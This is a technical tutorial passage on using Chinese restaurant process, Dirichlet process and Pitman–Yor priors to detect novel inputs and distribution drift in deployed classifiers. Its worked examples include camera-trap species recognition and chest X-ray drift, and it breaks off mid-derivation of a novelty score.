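# Nonparametric Bayesian priors for detecting novel inputs and regime changes in deployed models

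## What a deployed model has to detect

Novelty detection means recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a source absent from the model's training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD). A related task, change detection, means recognising that the process producing the inputs has changed. Bayesian nonparametric models, in which the number of groups can grow as data arrive, are one way to approach both tasks.

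SpeciesNet, for example, is a Google classifier that names the animals in photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras ("camera traps"). *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that Google trained it on more than 65 million images, and that it returns one of 2,498 categories and a confidence level for each animal it finds. Those categories leave out some Australian species, including the musky rat-kangaroo, so the model can only give a photograph of one a label it already has. The Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version to add the missing species.

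The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. A typical classifier computes a score f for each of its K labels and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, write in a slightly more general form:

p(label i) = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

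The label with the largest probability becomes the output, and that probability is the confidence. The K probabilities sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores, not on their overall level. Two labels with scores of 10 and 9 get 73% and 27%, and so do two labels with scores of −10 and −11.

SpeciesNet partly addresses this problem because its labels, according to Google's documentation, include broad groups such as "mammalia". The rat-kangaroo might therefore be correctly labelled "mammal". But a poor photograph of a familiar animal can get the same label, so a broad label is weak evidence of a new species. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) ran SpeciesNet on 20,212 British images, mostly of common animals such as roe deer and rabbits, and it returned the label "animal" 734 times and "mammal"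 506 times.

Fergus also built a classifier with 28 British animal classes and no class for an empty frame. A separate detector first locates the animals, and when it wrongly flags a patch of background, the classifier has to label it as one of the 28. This happened in 848 of the 2,857 frames marked empty, most often with the label "cat". A check of 48 of these frames found an animal in at least five, so some of the reference labels are wrong. Fergus then repeated the training from a newer network. Overall accuracy rose, but the same 848 frames received an animal label because the detector had not changed and the classifier still had no way to reject false detections.

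A forced answer does more harm when it comes with high confidence, and ReLU networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. These networks are a common design whose scores are linear functions of the input within each of many regions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, almost every direction contains distant inputs with confidence arbitrarily close to 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) restates the result in terms of scaling, with confidence tending to 1 as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This happens because the scaled input eventually stays within a single linear region, where the gap between the top score and the rest grows with distance.

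It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so the theorem does not directly apply to them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) adds that simple two-dimensional pictures of the effect are misleading, since deep networks filter their inputs for features relevant to the task. Measurements on real animals unknown to the model are a better guide, though the figures below vary a good deal.

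### Four kinds of event

A balloon drifting past a camera trap is a single odd input that may never recur, so the useful response is to that one photograph. In other settings the response also has to be immediate. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) discusses the fatal collision between an autonomous car and a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's vision system put the pedestrian in different classes from frame to frame, which Sjögren and Trygg consider a possible symptom of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A system that flags such a frame at once, rather than averaging over the past week, can fall back to safe behaviour.

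The musky rat-kangaroo, unlike the balloon, is a new class that recurs. Its first photograph needs the same immediate flag, but once there are thirty similar photographs, a reviewer would rather have one new group than thirty separate alarms. This case therefore requires deciding whether to flag each input, and then whether the flagged inputs, taken together, share a source.

An abrupt regime change affects the whole stream. A regime is a period in which the inputs follow one fixed probability distribution, and a regime change is a switch to another. Replacing a camera can cause one. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that the model will probably need further training for cameras whose infrared profile lies outside the training data. Flagging inputs one at a time can fail here in two ways. First, every night photograph may look unfamiliar although the animals are the usual ones.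 Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier should accept a known species in infrared even if all its training photographs were taken in daylight. Second, the regime may change without any single photograph looking unfamiliar. If foxes displace badgers at a site, each fox picture still looks ordinary, and only the proportions of the species have changed.

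COVID-19 abruptly changed the data hospitals saw and also introduced a new class. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* uses 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the disease emerged. It defines drift detection as a comparison between two sets of data, which means pooling evidence over time.

Gradual drift has no single point of change. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras, each for at least six months, while seasons, vegetation and migration altered both the backgrounds and the mix of species. They found that retraining on past images can reduce accuracy. Across twenty cameras, the simplest form of retraining on all past images gave an average accuracy of 53.2% on the next interval, against 75.8% for the untouched model. They attribute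 this to scarce and unbalanced training images as well as the drift. Detecting gradual drift again requires pooling evidence, but over a longer period, because neighbouring days look nearly alike.

Even a correct alarm about a stream needs interpretation. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* distinguishes changes that a statistical test can detect, changes that affect the information a classifier uses, and changes that worsen its performance. Snow might move a network's features (the vector of activations by which it represents an input) in directions that its final layer ignores. In the emergency department described in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, the pandemic somewhat worsened the performance of a classifier predicting which patients would need admission. It scored 0.856 before the pandemic and 0.826 during it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1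 is perfect.

### Errors, delay and AUROC

A detector that flags inputs whose novelty score exceeds a threshold can flag an input from a known source as new (a false alarm) or assign an input from a new source to a known one (a missed novelty). Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause more missed novelties. For example, four familiar images might have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three novel images might have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three novel images but gives one false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but misses a novel image. No threshold avoids both errors, because the familiar image at 0.6 scores above the novel image at 0.4.

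AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one novel and one familiar image, and the novel image scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

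The AUROC of plain softmax confidence depends heavily on the setting. Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took features from several existing networks, trained new output layers to recognise five African species, and tested them on six others. The AUROC was 0.523, barely above chance, with SpeciesNet's features and 0.744 with those of a general-purpose image network. Huo and colleagues, using features from a newer biological model and different sets of known animals, report 0.931 for African wildlife and 0.912 for Swedish wildlife. The 0.523 is not a fair measure of SpeciesNet as Google ships it, because the new classifier built on its features recognised only 8% of the lions it had trained on. Still, the results vary enough that a confidence threshold can't be trusted until it has been tested on the features and animals at hand.

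A detector with a high AUROC can also create a heavy workload of false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are. Liang and colleagues reduced missed novelties from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image collections, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. (They call missed novelties "false positives" because they treat familiar images as the positive class.) The other 5% of familiar images are false alarms. SpeciesNet can process about 30,000 images a day on a laptop, so 5% would be about 1,500 false alarms a day, perhaps for a handful of real novelties.

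Where the evidence is pooled, the detection delay also matters. This is the time, or the number of inputs, between a change and the alarm. Suppose 60% of a camera's images have shown badgers and 40% foxes, and the fox share jumps to 80%. Each fox image is then twice as probable under the new proportions as under the old, and each badger image a third as probable. The pooled evidence for the change is the product of these ratios. It takes about 15 images on average to reach 100 to 1, and about 22 to reach 1,000 to 1. The stricter limit gives fewer false alarms but delays the alarm by about a week if the camera takes one picture a day. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites monitoring of clinical AI with CUSUM charts, which accumulate deviations in a similar way.

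### Why a fixed set of causes is not enough

A mixture model describes a collection of inputs as coming from several unobserved sources, called latent causes. Each latent cause generates a group of similar inputs and forms one component of the mixture. In the example of the camera that photographs badgers and foxes, it has taken ten images so far, six of badgers and four of foxes. The network represents each image by a single feature, x, though real networks use hundreds or thousands. The values of x are normally distributed around −2 for badger images and around 2 for fox images, each with a standard deviation of 1.

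The prior is the probability of each cause before anyone looks at the new input. Here it is 0.6 for badger and 0.4 for fox. The likelihood is the height of a cause's curve at the observed x. It is a density, meaning probability per unit of x, and not itself a probability. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each cause once x is in hand:

P(cause k | x) = P(k) p(x | k) / [P(1) p(x | 1) + … + P(K) p(x | K)]

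For an image at x = 1, the fox likelihood is 0.242 and the badger likelihood is 0.0044. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.0968 and 0.0027, so the posterior probability of a fox is 0.0968/0.0995, or about 97%.

The denominator, 0.0995, is the predictive density, which is the density the model assigns to the next input, averaged over everything still uncertain. The calculation above averages only over which cause produced the input, while a fuller one also averages over each cause's parameters. Estimating the centre of the fox curve from four images gives a standard error of 0.5, and allowing for this error increases the curve's variance from 1 to 1.25.

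Suppose an image arrives at x = 8, six standard deviations from the fox mean and ten from the badger mean. Both likelihoods are tiny, but the badger's is far smaller, so the posterior probability of a fox is within about two parts in a hundred trillion of 1, higher than it was at x = 1. The log odds of fox against badger are 4x − 0.41, which is linear in x, so certainty grows with distance much as it does in a ReLU network. The denominator in Bayes' rule fell from 0.0995 at x = 1 to 0.0000000024 at x = 8, which indicates an unusual input, but dividing by it removes that information from the posterior.

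A fixed limit on predictive density is not enough to flag novel inputs, because density depends on the units of measurement. If x is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, every density falls by a factor of 100, so a density can only be called low by comparison with something else. Adding a spare component in advance requires someone to specify its location, and once the rat-kangaroos have filled it, no component is left for the next new species. A larger fixed K only delays running out of components.

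The nonparametric approach keeps some probability for a cause not yet seen, however many causes the model already has. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) does this with a Dirichlet process mixture, in which a rule called the Chinese restaurant process sets the prior weight of a new cause. To judge whether an input is new, the method compares the input's density under the known causes with its density under a new cause drawn from the prior, each multiplied by its prior weight.

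## A prior in which the number of causes grows with the data

The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) sets the prior weight of a new cause with a single positive number, the concentration parameter α. Suppose n inputs have arrived and existing cause k has produced n_k of them. Before anyone looks at the next input, its prior probabilities are:

P(existing cause k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new cause) = α / (n + α)

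The camera has photographed six badgers and four foxes. With α = 1, the prior probability that the next image shows a badger is 6/11, a fox 4/11, and something new 1/11, or about 9%. The prior weights a new cause as if α inputs already belonged to it.

The Chinese restaurant process is named for a metaphor in which customers, representing inputs, enter a restaurant one at a time and sit at tables, representing causes. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to α. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, credit the metaphor to the mathematicians Pitman and Dubins, who were thinking of the seemingly endless seating in San Francisco's Chinese restaurants.

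Suppose the camera's first five images showed a badger, a badger, a fox, a badger and a fox. With α = 1, the prior probabilities just before each image were:

| Image | Animal | Badger cause | Fox cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | badger | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | badger | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| 3 | fox | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| 4 | badger | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | fox | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The first image must start a new cause because none exists yet. The prior probability of the whole grouping is the product of the entries for what happened: 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/60.

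### The rule as the limit of a finite mixture

As K grows, an ordinary mixture with K causes leads to the same rule. The proportions of the K causes are unknown, so they need a prior, usually a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. This distribution is over sets of K proportions that sum to one, and it treats all the causes alike. Each cause gets the parameter α/K, so the parameters add up to α.

The derivation needs two standard facts about this distribution, both of which appear in Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*. The expected proportion of a cause is its parameter divided by the total, and observing an input from a cause adds 1 to that cause's parameter. After n inputs, therefore:

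P(cause k) = (n_k + α/K) / (n + α)

For a cause that already has inputs, α/K shrinks to nothing as K grows, which leaves n_k/(n + α). Any single empty cause has a vanishing probability, but there are many of them. If K₊ causes have inputs, the other K − K₊ together have probability

α(1 − K₊/K) / (n + α)

which tends to α/(n + α). In the camera example with K = 10, the eight spare causes share 7.3%. With K = 1,000, the 998 spare causes share 9.07%, and the limit is 9.09%. The spare causes never run out, and none of them needs a location until an input arrives to start it.

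The prior must divide α by K. If each cause had the full parameter α, the parameters would sum to Kα, and as K goes to infinity every input would start its own cause.

### Exchangeability

The rule handles inputs one at a time, but their order does not affect the probability of a grouping. If the same five images arrive in the order fox, badger, fox, badger, badger, the probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their product is again 1/60.

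This holds in general. The denominators are α, α + 1, α + 2 and so on, whatever the grouping. In the numerators, each cause contributes α for its first input, 1 for its second, 2 for its third, up to n_k − 1 for its last. Changing the order of the inputs only rearranges these factors. As Gershman and Blei show, the probability of a grouping of n inputs into K causes is

P(grouping) = α^K × (n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]

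which depends only on the number of causes and their sizes. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It has a practical use, which *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) points out: any input can count as the last to arrive. A program can therefore take an old image out of its group, apply the same rule to it with the other n − 1 images in place, and reassign it. Many fitting algorithms do exactly this, over and over.

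Exchangeability also prevents this prior from detecting an abrupt switch. The prior assigns a hundred badgers followed by a hundred foxes the same probability as the same animals in a random order. Detecting the switch requires a prior that depends on time.

### How many causes to expect

Input number i + 1 starts a new cause with probability α/(α + i), however the earlier inputs fell into groups. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of causes after n inputs:

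E[K_n] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1) ≈ α ln(1 + n/α)

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve α/(α + t) between 0 and n. It is always too low, but by less than one cause.

With α = 1, the exact expected number of causes is about 7.5 at 1,000 inputs and 14.4 at 1,000,000. *Negative Binomial Process Count and Mixture Modeling* (2012) writes the number of causes as a sum of independent yes-or-no draws, one for each input. Because the draws are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation is about 2.4 causes at 1,000 inputs and 3.6 at 1,000,000.

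The number of causes grows very slowly, by about 0.69α with each doubling of the data, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs or from one million to two million. With α = 1, SpeciesNet's 65 million training images would contain about 19 causes on average, while the classifier has 2,498 categories. A category need not correspond to exactly one cause, but the gap is wide enough to rule out α = 1 as a neutral default.

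### The Dirichlet process

The seating rule determines which inputs share a cause, but not the parameters of each cause. A Dirichlet process mixture draws these parameters from a base distribution, G₀, for each new cause. In the camera example, a cause's only unknown parameter is the centre of its curve, and G₀ could be a normal distribution with mean 0.

Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process as a random probability distribution, G. For any division of the possible centres into a finite number of regions, B₁ to B_m, the probabilities G assigns to the regions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG₀(B₁), …, αG₀(B_m). On average, G assigns each region the same probability as G₀ does, and α controls how much G varies around that average. For instance, G₀ assigns a probability of 0.5 to centres above 0. The probability G assigns to them has a standard deviation of 0.35 when α =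 1 and 0.05 when α = 100.

Ferguson also proved that G is discrete, meaning it puts all its probability on individual points, even when G₀ is continuous. Repeated draws from G will therefore eventually produce exactly the same value more than once. He considered discreteness a disadvantage for some problems, such as testing whether continuous measurements follow a uniform distribution.

In a mixture, however, the coincidences are useful, because the draws from G are centres, not images. Two badger images can share the centre −2 and still differ in x, because each has its own noise around the centre. Antoniak (1974) derived the posterior for draws observed with random error in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*. Ross, Markwick and Tiwari (2026) also give discreteness as the reason to use a mixture for continuous data in *dirichletprocess*,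 an R package for fitting these models.

The CRP follows from averaging over G. Ferguson's main theorem is that the posterior after n draws from G is also a Dirichlet process, with one unit of weight added at each value drawn. The next draw therefore repeats a value already seen n_k times with probability n_k/(n + α), and is a new draw from G₀ with probability α/(n + α). Antoniak describes α as a kind of "prior sample size", since it weights G₀ against the n observations.

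Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, derived the Dirichlet process from the seating rule. Their urn initially holds a total amount α of colour, spread over a continuum of shades according to G₀. Each draw returns the colour to the urn and adds one more unit of it. They proved that the proportions in the urn converge to a random discrete distribution, that this limit is a Dirichlet process, and that the draws are independent given the limit. The seating rule and Ferguson's definition therefore describe the same model, and a programmer can use whichever is more convenient.

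Neither description shows directly how to construct G. Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, supplied a recipe, which statisticians call stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction β₁. Then break a fraction β₂ off what remains, and continue without end. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + α). The length of the k-th piece is

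π_k = β_k (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − β_{k−1})

and this is the weight of the k-th cause, whose centre is an independent draw from G₀. If the first three fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.06, with 0.14 left for all the other causes.

These weights are also the long-run shares of the causes in the CRP, in the order the causes first appear. In *The origins of the stick breaking representation for Dirichlet priors* (2017), Sethuraman recalls first seeing a special case of the construction while studying Blackwell and MacQueen's paper.

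In practice, a program breaks the stick only a finite number of times. The average length left after m breaks is [α/(1 + α)]^m. Ten breaks leave an average of about 0.1% of the stick when α = 1 and 39% when α = 10, so the program must make more breaks when α is larger.

### The decline of prior novelty

With α = 1, the prior probability of a new cause is 9.1% after ten inputs, 0.1% after a thousand and 0.0001% after a million. After n inputs, it is close to α/n when n is large. SpeciesNet can process 30,000 images a day on a laptop. At that rate, a detector that counts every input it has processed reaches a million in about five weeks.

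The evidence needed to report something new rises accordingly. Suppose that after ten images, an image three standard deviations from the badger centre lies on the boundary between "badger" and "new". After a million images in the same proportions, the boundary is about 5.7 standard deviations out. This assumes that the badger centre is known and that the density under a new cause is the same at both points. A new species whose images mostly fall between those distances would trigger alarms at first but almost none five weeks later.

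Some decline is reasonable, because if one unchanging process produces all the images, a million photographs of only two species are good evidence that a third is rare. But the process that produces a deployed detector's images often changes. A new species moves into the area, or someone moves the camera, and neither event becomes less likely because the detector has processed more images.

The count n is also somewhat arbitrary. Twenty frames of one badger on one visit count as twenty inputs, although they contain little more information than a single frame. If the designer includes a large training set in n, the prior probability of novelty is already tiny on the first day of deployment.

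The simplest remedy is to take the counts only from a fixed reference set, not from inputs seen in deployment. The prior probability of a new cause then stays constant, but grouping the flagged inputs becomes a separate task.

Another option is to keep updating the counts but hold the probability of a new cause at a constant ε, with the existing causes sharing the rest in proportion to their sizes. The sequence is then no longer exchangeable. For example, badger, badger, fox has probability (1 − ε)ε, and badger, fox, badger has half that probability, although both contain two badgers and a fox. Ishwaran and Zarepour (2003) give conditions under which modified urn rules avoid this problem in *Random probability measures via Polya sequences*.

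### The Pitman–Yor rule

The Pitman–Yor process slows the decline and keeps exchangeability. It has two parameters, a strength θ and a discount d. When K causes exist after n inputs, the rule is:

P(existing cause k) = (n_k − d) / (θ + n)

P(new cause) = (θ + dK) / (θ + n)

The rule subtracts d from the count of every existing cause and adds the total, dK, to the weight of a new one. Usually 0 ≤ d < 1 and θ > −d. Setting d = 0 gives the CRP with α = θ. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) also allows a negative d if θ = −md for some whole number m. The probability of a new cause then drops to zero once m causes exist, which gives a finite mixture.

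With d between 0 and 1, the number of causes grows as a power of n. *A recursive distribution equation for the stable tree* (2018) states the exact result: K divided by n^d converges to a random limit. The difference from the CRP is large:

| Inputs so far | Expected causes, CRP (α = 1) | Next input is new, CRP | Expected causes, Pitman–Yor (θ = 1, d = 0.5) | Next input is new, Pitman–Yor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
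| 10 | 2.9 | 9.1% | 5.4 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.1% | 69 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.0001% | 2,255 | 0.11% |

The Pitman–Yor percentages are averages, because the probability depends on how many causes have appeared. If a camera has recorded only badgers and foxes in a million images, K is still 2, and the probability of a new cause is (1 + 0.5 × 2)/1,000,001, or 0.0002%, only twice the CRP figure. The Pitman–Yor rule therefore helps when new causes keep appearing, but does very little when a third animal appears after years of the same two.

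Plotting the number of kinds found against the number of inputs in a labelled sample of past inputs can help in choosing between the rules. Under the CRP, each tenfold increase in inputs eventually adds about 2.3α kinds. Under Pitman–Yor, it multiplies the number of kinds by about 10^d, which is 3.2 when d = 0.5. A service that receives pictures from ever more places might follow the Pitman–Yor pattern, but a single camera in one wood probably won't, because the number of species there is limited.

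The discount also encourages small groups. Suppose the camera's eleventh image shows a rat-kangaroo and starts a third cause. With the CRP and α = 1, the twelfth image has a prior probability of 1/12 of joining that cause and 1/12 of starting another. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.5/12 and 2.5/12. The model is therefore more likely to split thirty rat-kangaroo images across several groups, unless their features are similar enough to outweigh the prior.

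### What "infinite capacity" means

Infinite capacity means the model has no maximum number of causes. Gershman and Blei emphasise that a finite data set still uses only finitely many. The number of causes in use cannot exceed the number of inputs, and it is usually much smaller. A program has to store only the causes that have inputs, because a single calculation with the base distribution covers the rest.

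The designer still determines what forms the causes can take. In the camera example, each cause is a normal curve with standard deviation 1 and a centre drawn from G₀. If G₀ makes centres near x = 8 extremely improbable, the model gives little probability to a new cause for an animal observed there, even though the number of possible causes is unlimited. A new species whose images cluster around −2 would look like more badgers, because the feature does not distinguish the two species.

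A cause also doesn't have to correspond to a single species. Ross and colleagues note that a Dirichlet process mixture of normal curves can approximate any continuous distribution, so the model may split a lopsided cluster of badger images into two causes. The model doesn't name new causes either, so someone still has to look at the photographs to recognise a rat-kangaroo.

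## Scoring one input: known cause or new cause

The Chinese restaurant process supplies the prior weights of the known causes and of a new one. Scoring an input x combines these weights with how well each cause accounts for x, in three steps:

1. For each known cause k, multiply its count n_k by the known-cause predictive, p(x | cause k). This is the density of x under that cause, averaged over whatever is still uncertain about the cause's parameters.
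2. Multiply α by the new-cause predictive, p(x | new). This is the density of x under a cause drawn afresh from the base distribution, averaged over all the parameters it might have.
3. Divide each product by the sum of all the products.

The probability of a new cause is therefore

P(new | x) = α p(x | new) / [α p(x | new) + n_1 p(x | cause 1) + … + n_K p(x | cause K)]

The factor 1/(n + α) in the prior weights appears in every term and cancels.

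Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, use the same products to sort a stream of images into known and new categories, but they pick the largest product instead of adding up the products for the known causes. The two procedures can disagree. If an image has a 30% probability of being a badger, 30% of being a fox and 40% of being something new, the largest product belongs to the new cause, although the image has a 60% probability of showing a known species. The sum is the better basis for a novelty alarm, while a program can use the largest product to choose a group for the image.

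### Normal causes with a known spread

Suppose each cause is a normal curve with known variance σ², and the base distribution for the centres is normal with mean m₀ and variance s². After n_k inputs with average x̄_k, the centre of cause k has a normal posterior with

variance v_k = 1 / (1/s² + n_k/σ²)

mean m_k = v_k (m₀/s² + n_k x̄_k/σ²)

The mean is a compromise between m₀ and the average of the inputs, and it moves towards the inputs as they accumulate. Writing N(x; m, v) for the height at x of a normal curve with mean m and variance v, the two predictives are:

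p(x | cause k) = N(x; m_k, σ² + v_k)

p(x | new) = N(x; m₀, σ² + s²)

Each variance is the sum of the noise around the centre and the uncertainty about the centre. Setting n_k = 0 in the formula for a known cause gives the formula for a new cause. Linderman and colleagues give the version for feature vectors, in which covariance matrices replace σ² and s².

Suppose from here on that the camera has only one known cause, with 1,000 badger images, and that the feature is shifted so that their mean is 0. The standard deviation within a cause is 1, the base distribution for centres has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and α = 1. The predictive distribution then has variance 1.001 for the known cause and 101 for a new cause.

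| x | 1,000 × known-cause predictive | 1 × new-cause predictive | Probability of a new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 399 | 0.0397 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 4.45 | 0.0380 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.0367 | 21.4% |
| 5 | 0.00150 | 0.0351 | 95.9% |

Between x = 3 and x = 5, the badger column falls by a factor of about 3,000, while the new-cause column barely changes. At x = 5, the density under a new cause is about 23,000 times the density under the badger cause. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for badgers, so the posterior odds are about 23 to 1 for a new cause.

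The two explanations are equally probable at x = 4.3. If badger features follow a normal curve, only about one badger image in 60,000 lies farther out than that in either direction. But a new species centred at x = 3 with the same spread would have only about 9% of its images beyond the boundary, so the rule would miss most of them.

### When the spread is also unknown

A designer rarely knows the spread of every cause in advance. The base distribution can then cover both the centre μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariances between features. A common choice is the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, because the posterior has the same form as the prior and updating it takes only a few sums. It has four parameters:

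- μ₀ is the expected centre.
- κ₀ is the weight of μ₀, measured in inputs.
- Ψ₀ is a matrix that sets the typical covariance.
- ν₀ controls how closely the covariances of different causes resemble each other.

With D features, the average covariance under the prior is Ψ₀/(ν₀ − D − 1), provided that ν₀ is greater than D + 1. Gu and colleagues derive the updates after n_k inputs:

κ_k = κ₀ + n_k

ν_k = ν₀ + n_k

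μ_k = (κ₀ μ₀ + n_k x̄_k) / (κ₀ + n_k)

Ψ_k = Ψ₀ + S_k + [κ₀ n_k / (κ₀ + n_k)] (x̄_k − μ₀)(x̄_k − μ₀)ᵀ

Here S_k is the scatter, the sum of (x − x̄_k)(x − x̄_k)ᵀ over the inputs assigned to cause k. The last term in Ψ_k arises because the prior gives the centres a covariance of Σ/κ₀, so a centre far from μ₀ is some evidence that Σ is large.

Averaging the normal curve over all plausible values of μ and Σ gives a multivariate Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. Its parameters for cause k are:

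centre: μ_k

scale matrix: (κ_k + 1) Ψ_k / [κ_k (ν_k − D + 1)]

degrees of freedom: ν_k − D + 1

The new-cause predictive has the same form, with μ₀, κ₀, Ψ₀ and ν₀ in place of the updated values. The distribution has heavy tails when the degrees of freedom are few and approaches a normal distribution as they increase.

A cause with few inputs has a wide predictive distribution for two reasons. The cause's centre is uncertain, which contributes the factor (κ_k + 1)/κ_k. When κ₀ is small, this factor is almost 2 after one input and close to 1 after a thousand. The cause's spread is also uncertain, since two similar images might come from a cause with little variation or be similar by chance. This uncertainty makes the tails heavier.

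The table below gives the central range that contains 99.9% of the predictive distribution. It assumes that the inputs average 0 and their squares average 1. The last column uses μ₀ = 0, κ₀ = 0.01, Ψ₀ = 2 and ν₀ = 4, which gives a new cause the same predictive variance as before, 101.

| Inputs in the cause | Known variance (normal) | Unknown variance (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a new cause) | ±33 | ±61 |
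| 2 | ±4.0 | ±6.0 |
| 10 | ±3.5 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.3 | ±3.3 |

With 1,000 badger images, the probability of a new cause at x = 5 is 96% whether or not the variance is known. With only ten, it is 99.9% if the variance is known and 96.6% if it isn't, because badgers might vary more than those ten images suggest. The wide predictive distribution also helps new groups grow, since a group with two rat-kangaroo images can still take in a third that looks rather different. The distribution usually narrows as inputs arrive, though an input far from the others increases S_k and can widen it again.

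### Why low density is not enough

The rule flags x = 5 because a new cause explains it much better than the badger cause does. The units of x do not affect this comparison because they scale both densities equally, but they do rule out a fixed limit on density.

The answer therefore depends on what a new cause predicts, as well as on how badly the known causes fit. If the designer increases the standard deviation of the base distribution from 10 to 100, the density of x = 5 under the badger cause hardly changes, but the probability of a new cause falls from 96% to 73%. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it falls to 21%. A base distribution this wide puts most of its probability on centres far from any real animal, so little remains near x = 5. A vague base distribution, which a designer may choose out of caution, therefore makes the detector less sensitive.

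Gu and colleagues contrast this comparison with the methods that most earlier researchers used for the same task. Those methods assign an image to the nearest category if it is close enough and otherwise start a new one, without weighing any evidence for the new category itself. The allowed distance is typically fixed or set by a rule of thumb, so it does not shrink as a category collects images and its centre becomes better known.

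Earlier work on deep generative models had already shown that density is a weak novelty score. These models learn a probability distribution over whole images, and Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could reject inputs with low density under such a distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model whose densities can be calculated exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

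The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and the house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low density would have ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

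Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the variances of the two collections. In the running example, suppose a new source produces inputs centred on 0, like the badgers, but with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its inputs all fall near the peak of the badger curve, so their average log density is about 0.5 higher than the badgers' own. Over 3,072 such independent features, the difference adds up to about 1,500.

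Likelihood ratios were one response. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team led by Ren in 2019 trained a second generative model on the background of the data and scored each input by the ratio of the two models' densities. Anything that raises both densities by the same factor cancels out.

The comparison between known and new causes is also a likelihood ratio, with the new-cause predictive distribution as the background model. It still cannot detect every new source. Each input from the narrow source at 0 gets only about a 0.01% probability of coming from a new cause, because a single input near 0 looks exactly like a typical badger.

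### A score and a threshold

Linderman and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, rewrite the rule so that α appears only in a threshold. The derivation starts from the odds that x comes from some known cause:

P(known | x) / P(new | x) = [n_1 p(x | cause 1) + … + n_K p(x | cause K)] / [α p(x | new)]

Let n̄ be the average number of inputs per known cause. Dividing the top and bottom by n̄ and taking natural logarithms gives

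log odds of a known cause = score(x) − log(α/n̄)

score(x) = log [(n_1/n̄) e^{λ_1} + … + (n_K/n̄) e^{λ_K}]

λ_k = log [p(x | cause k) / p(x | new)]

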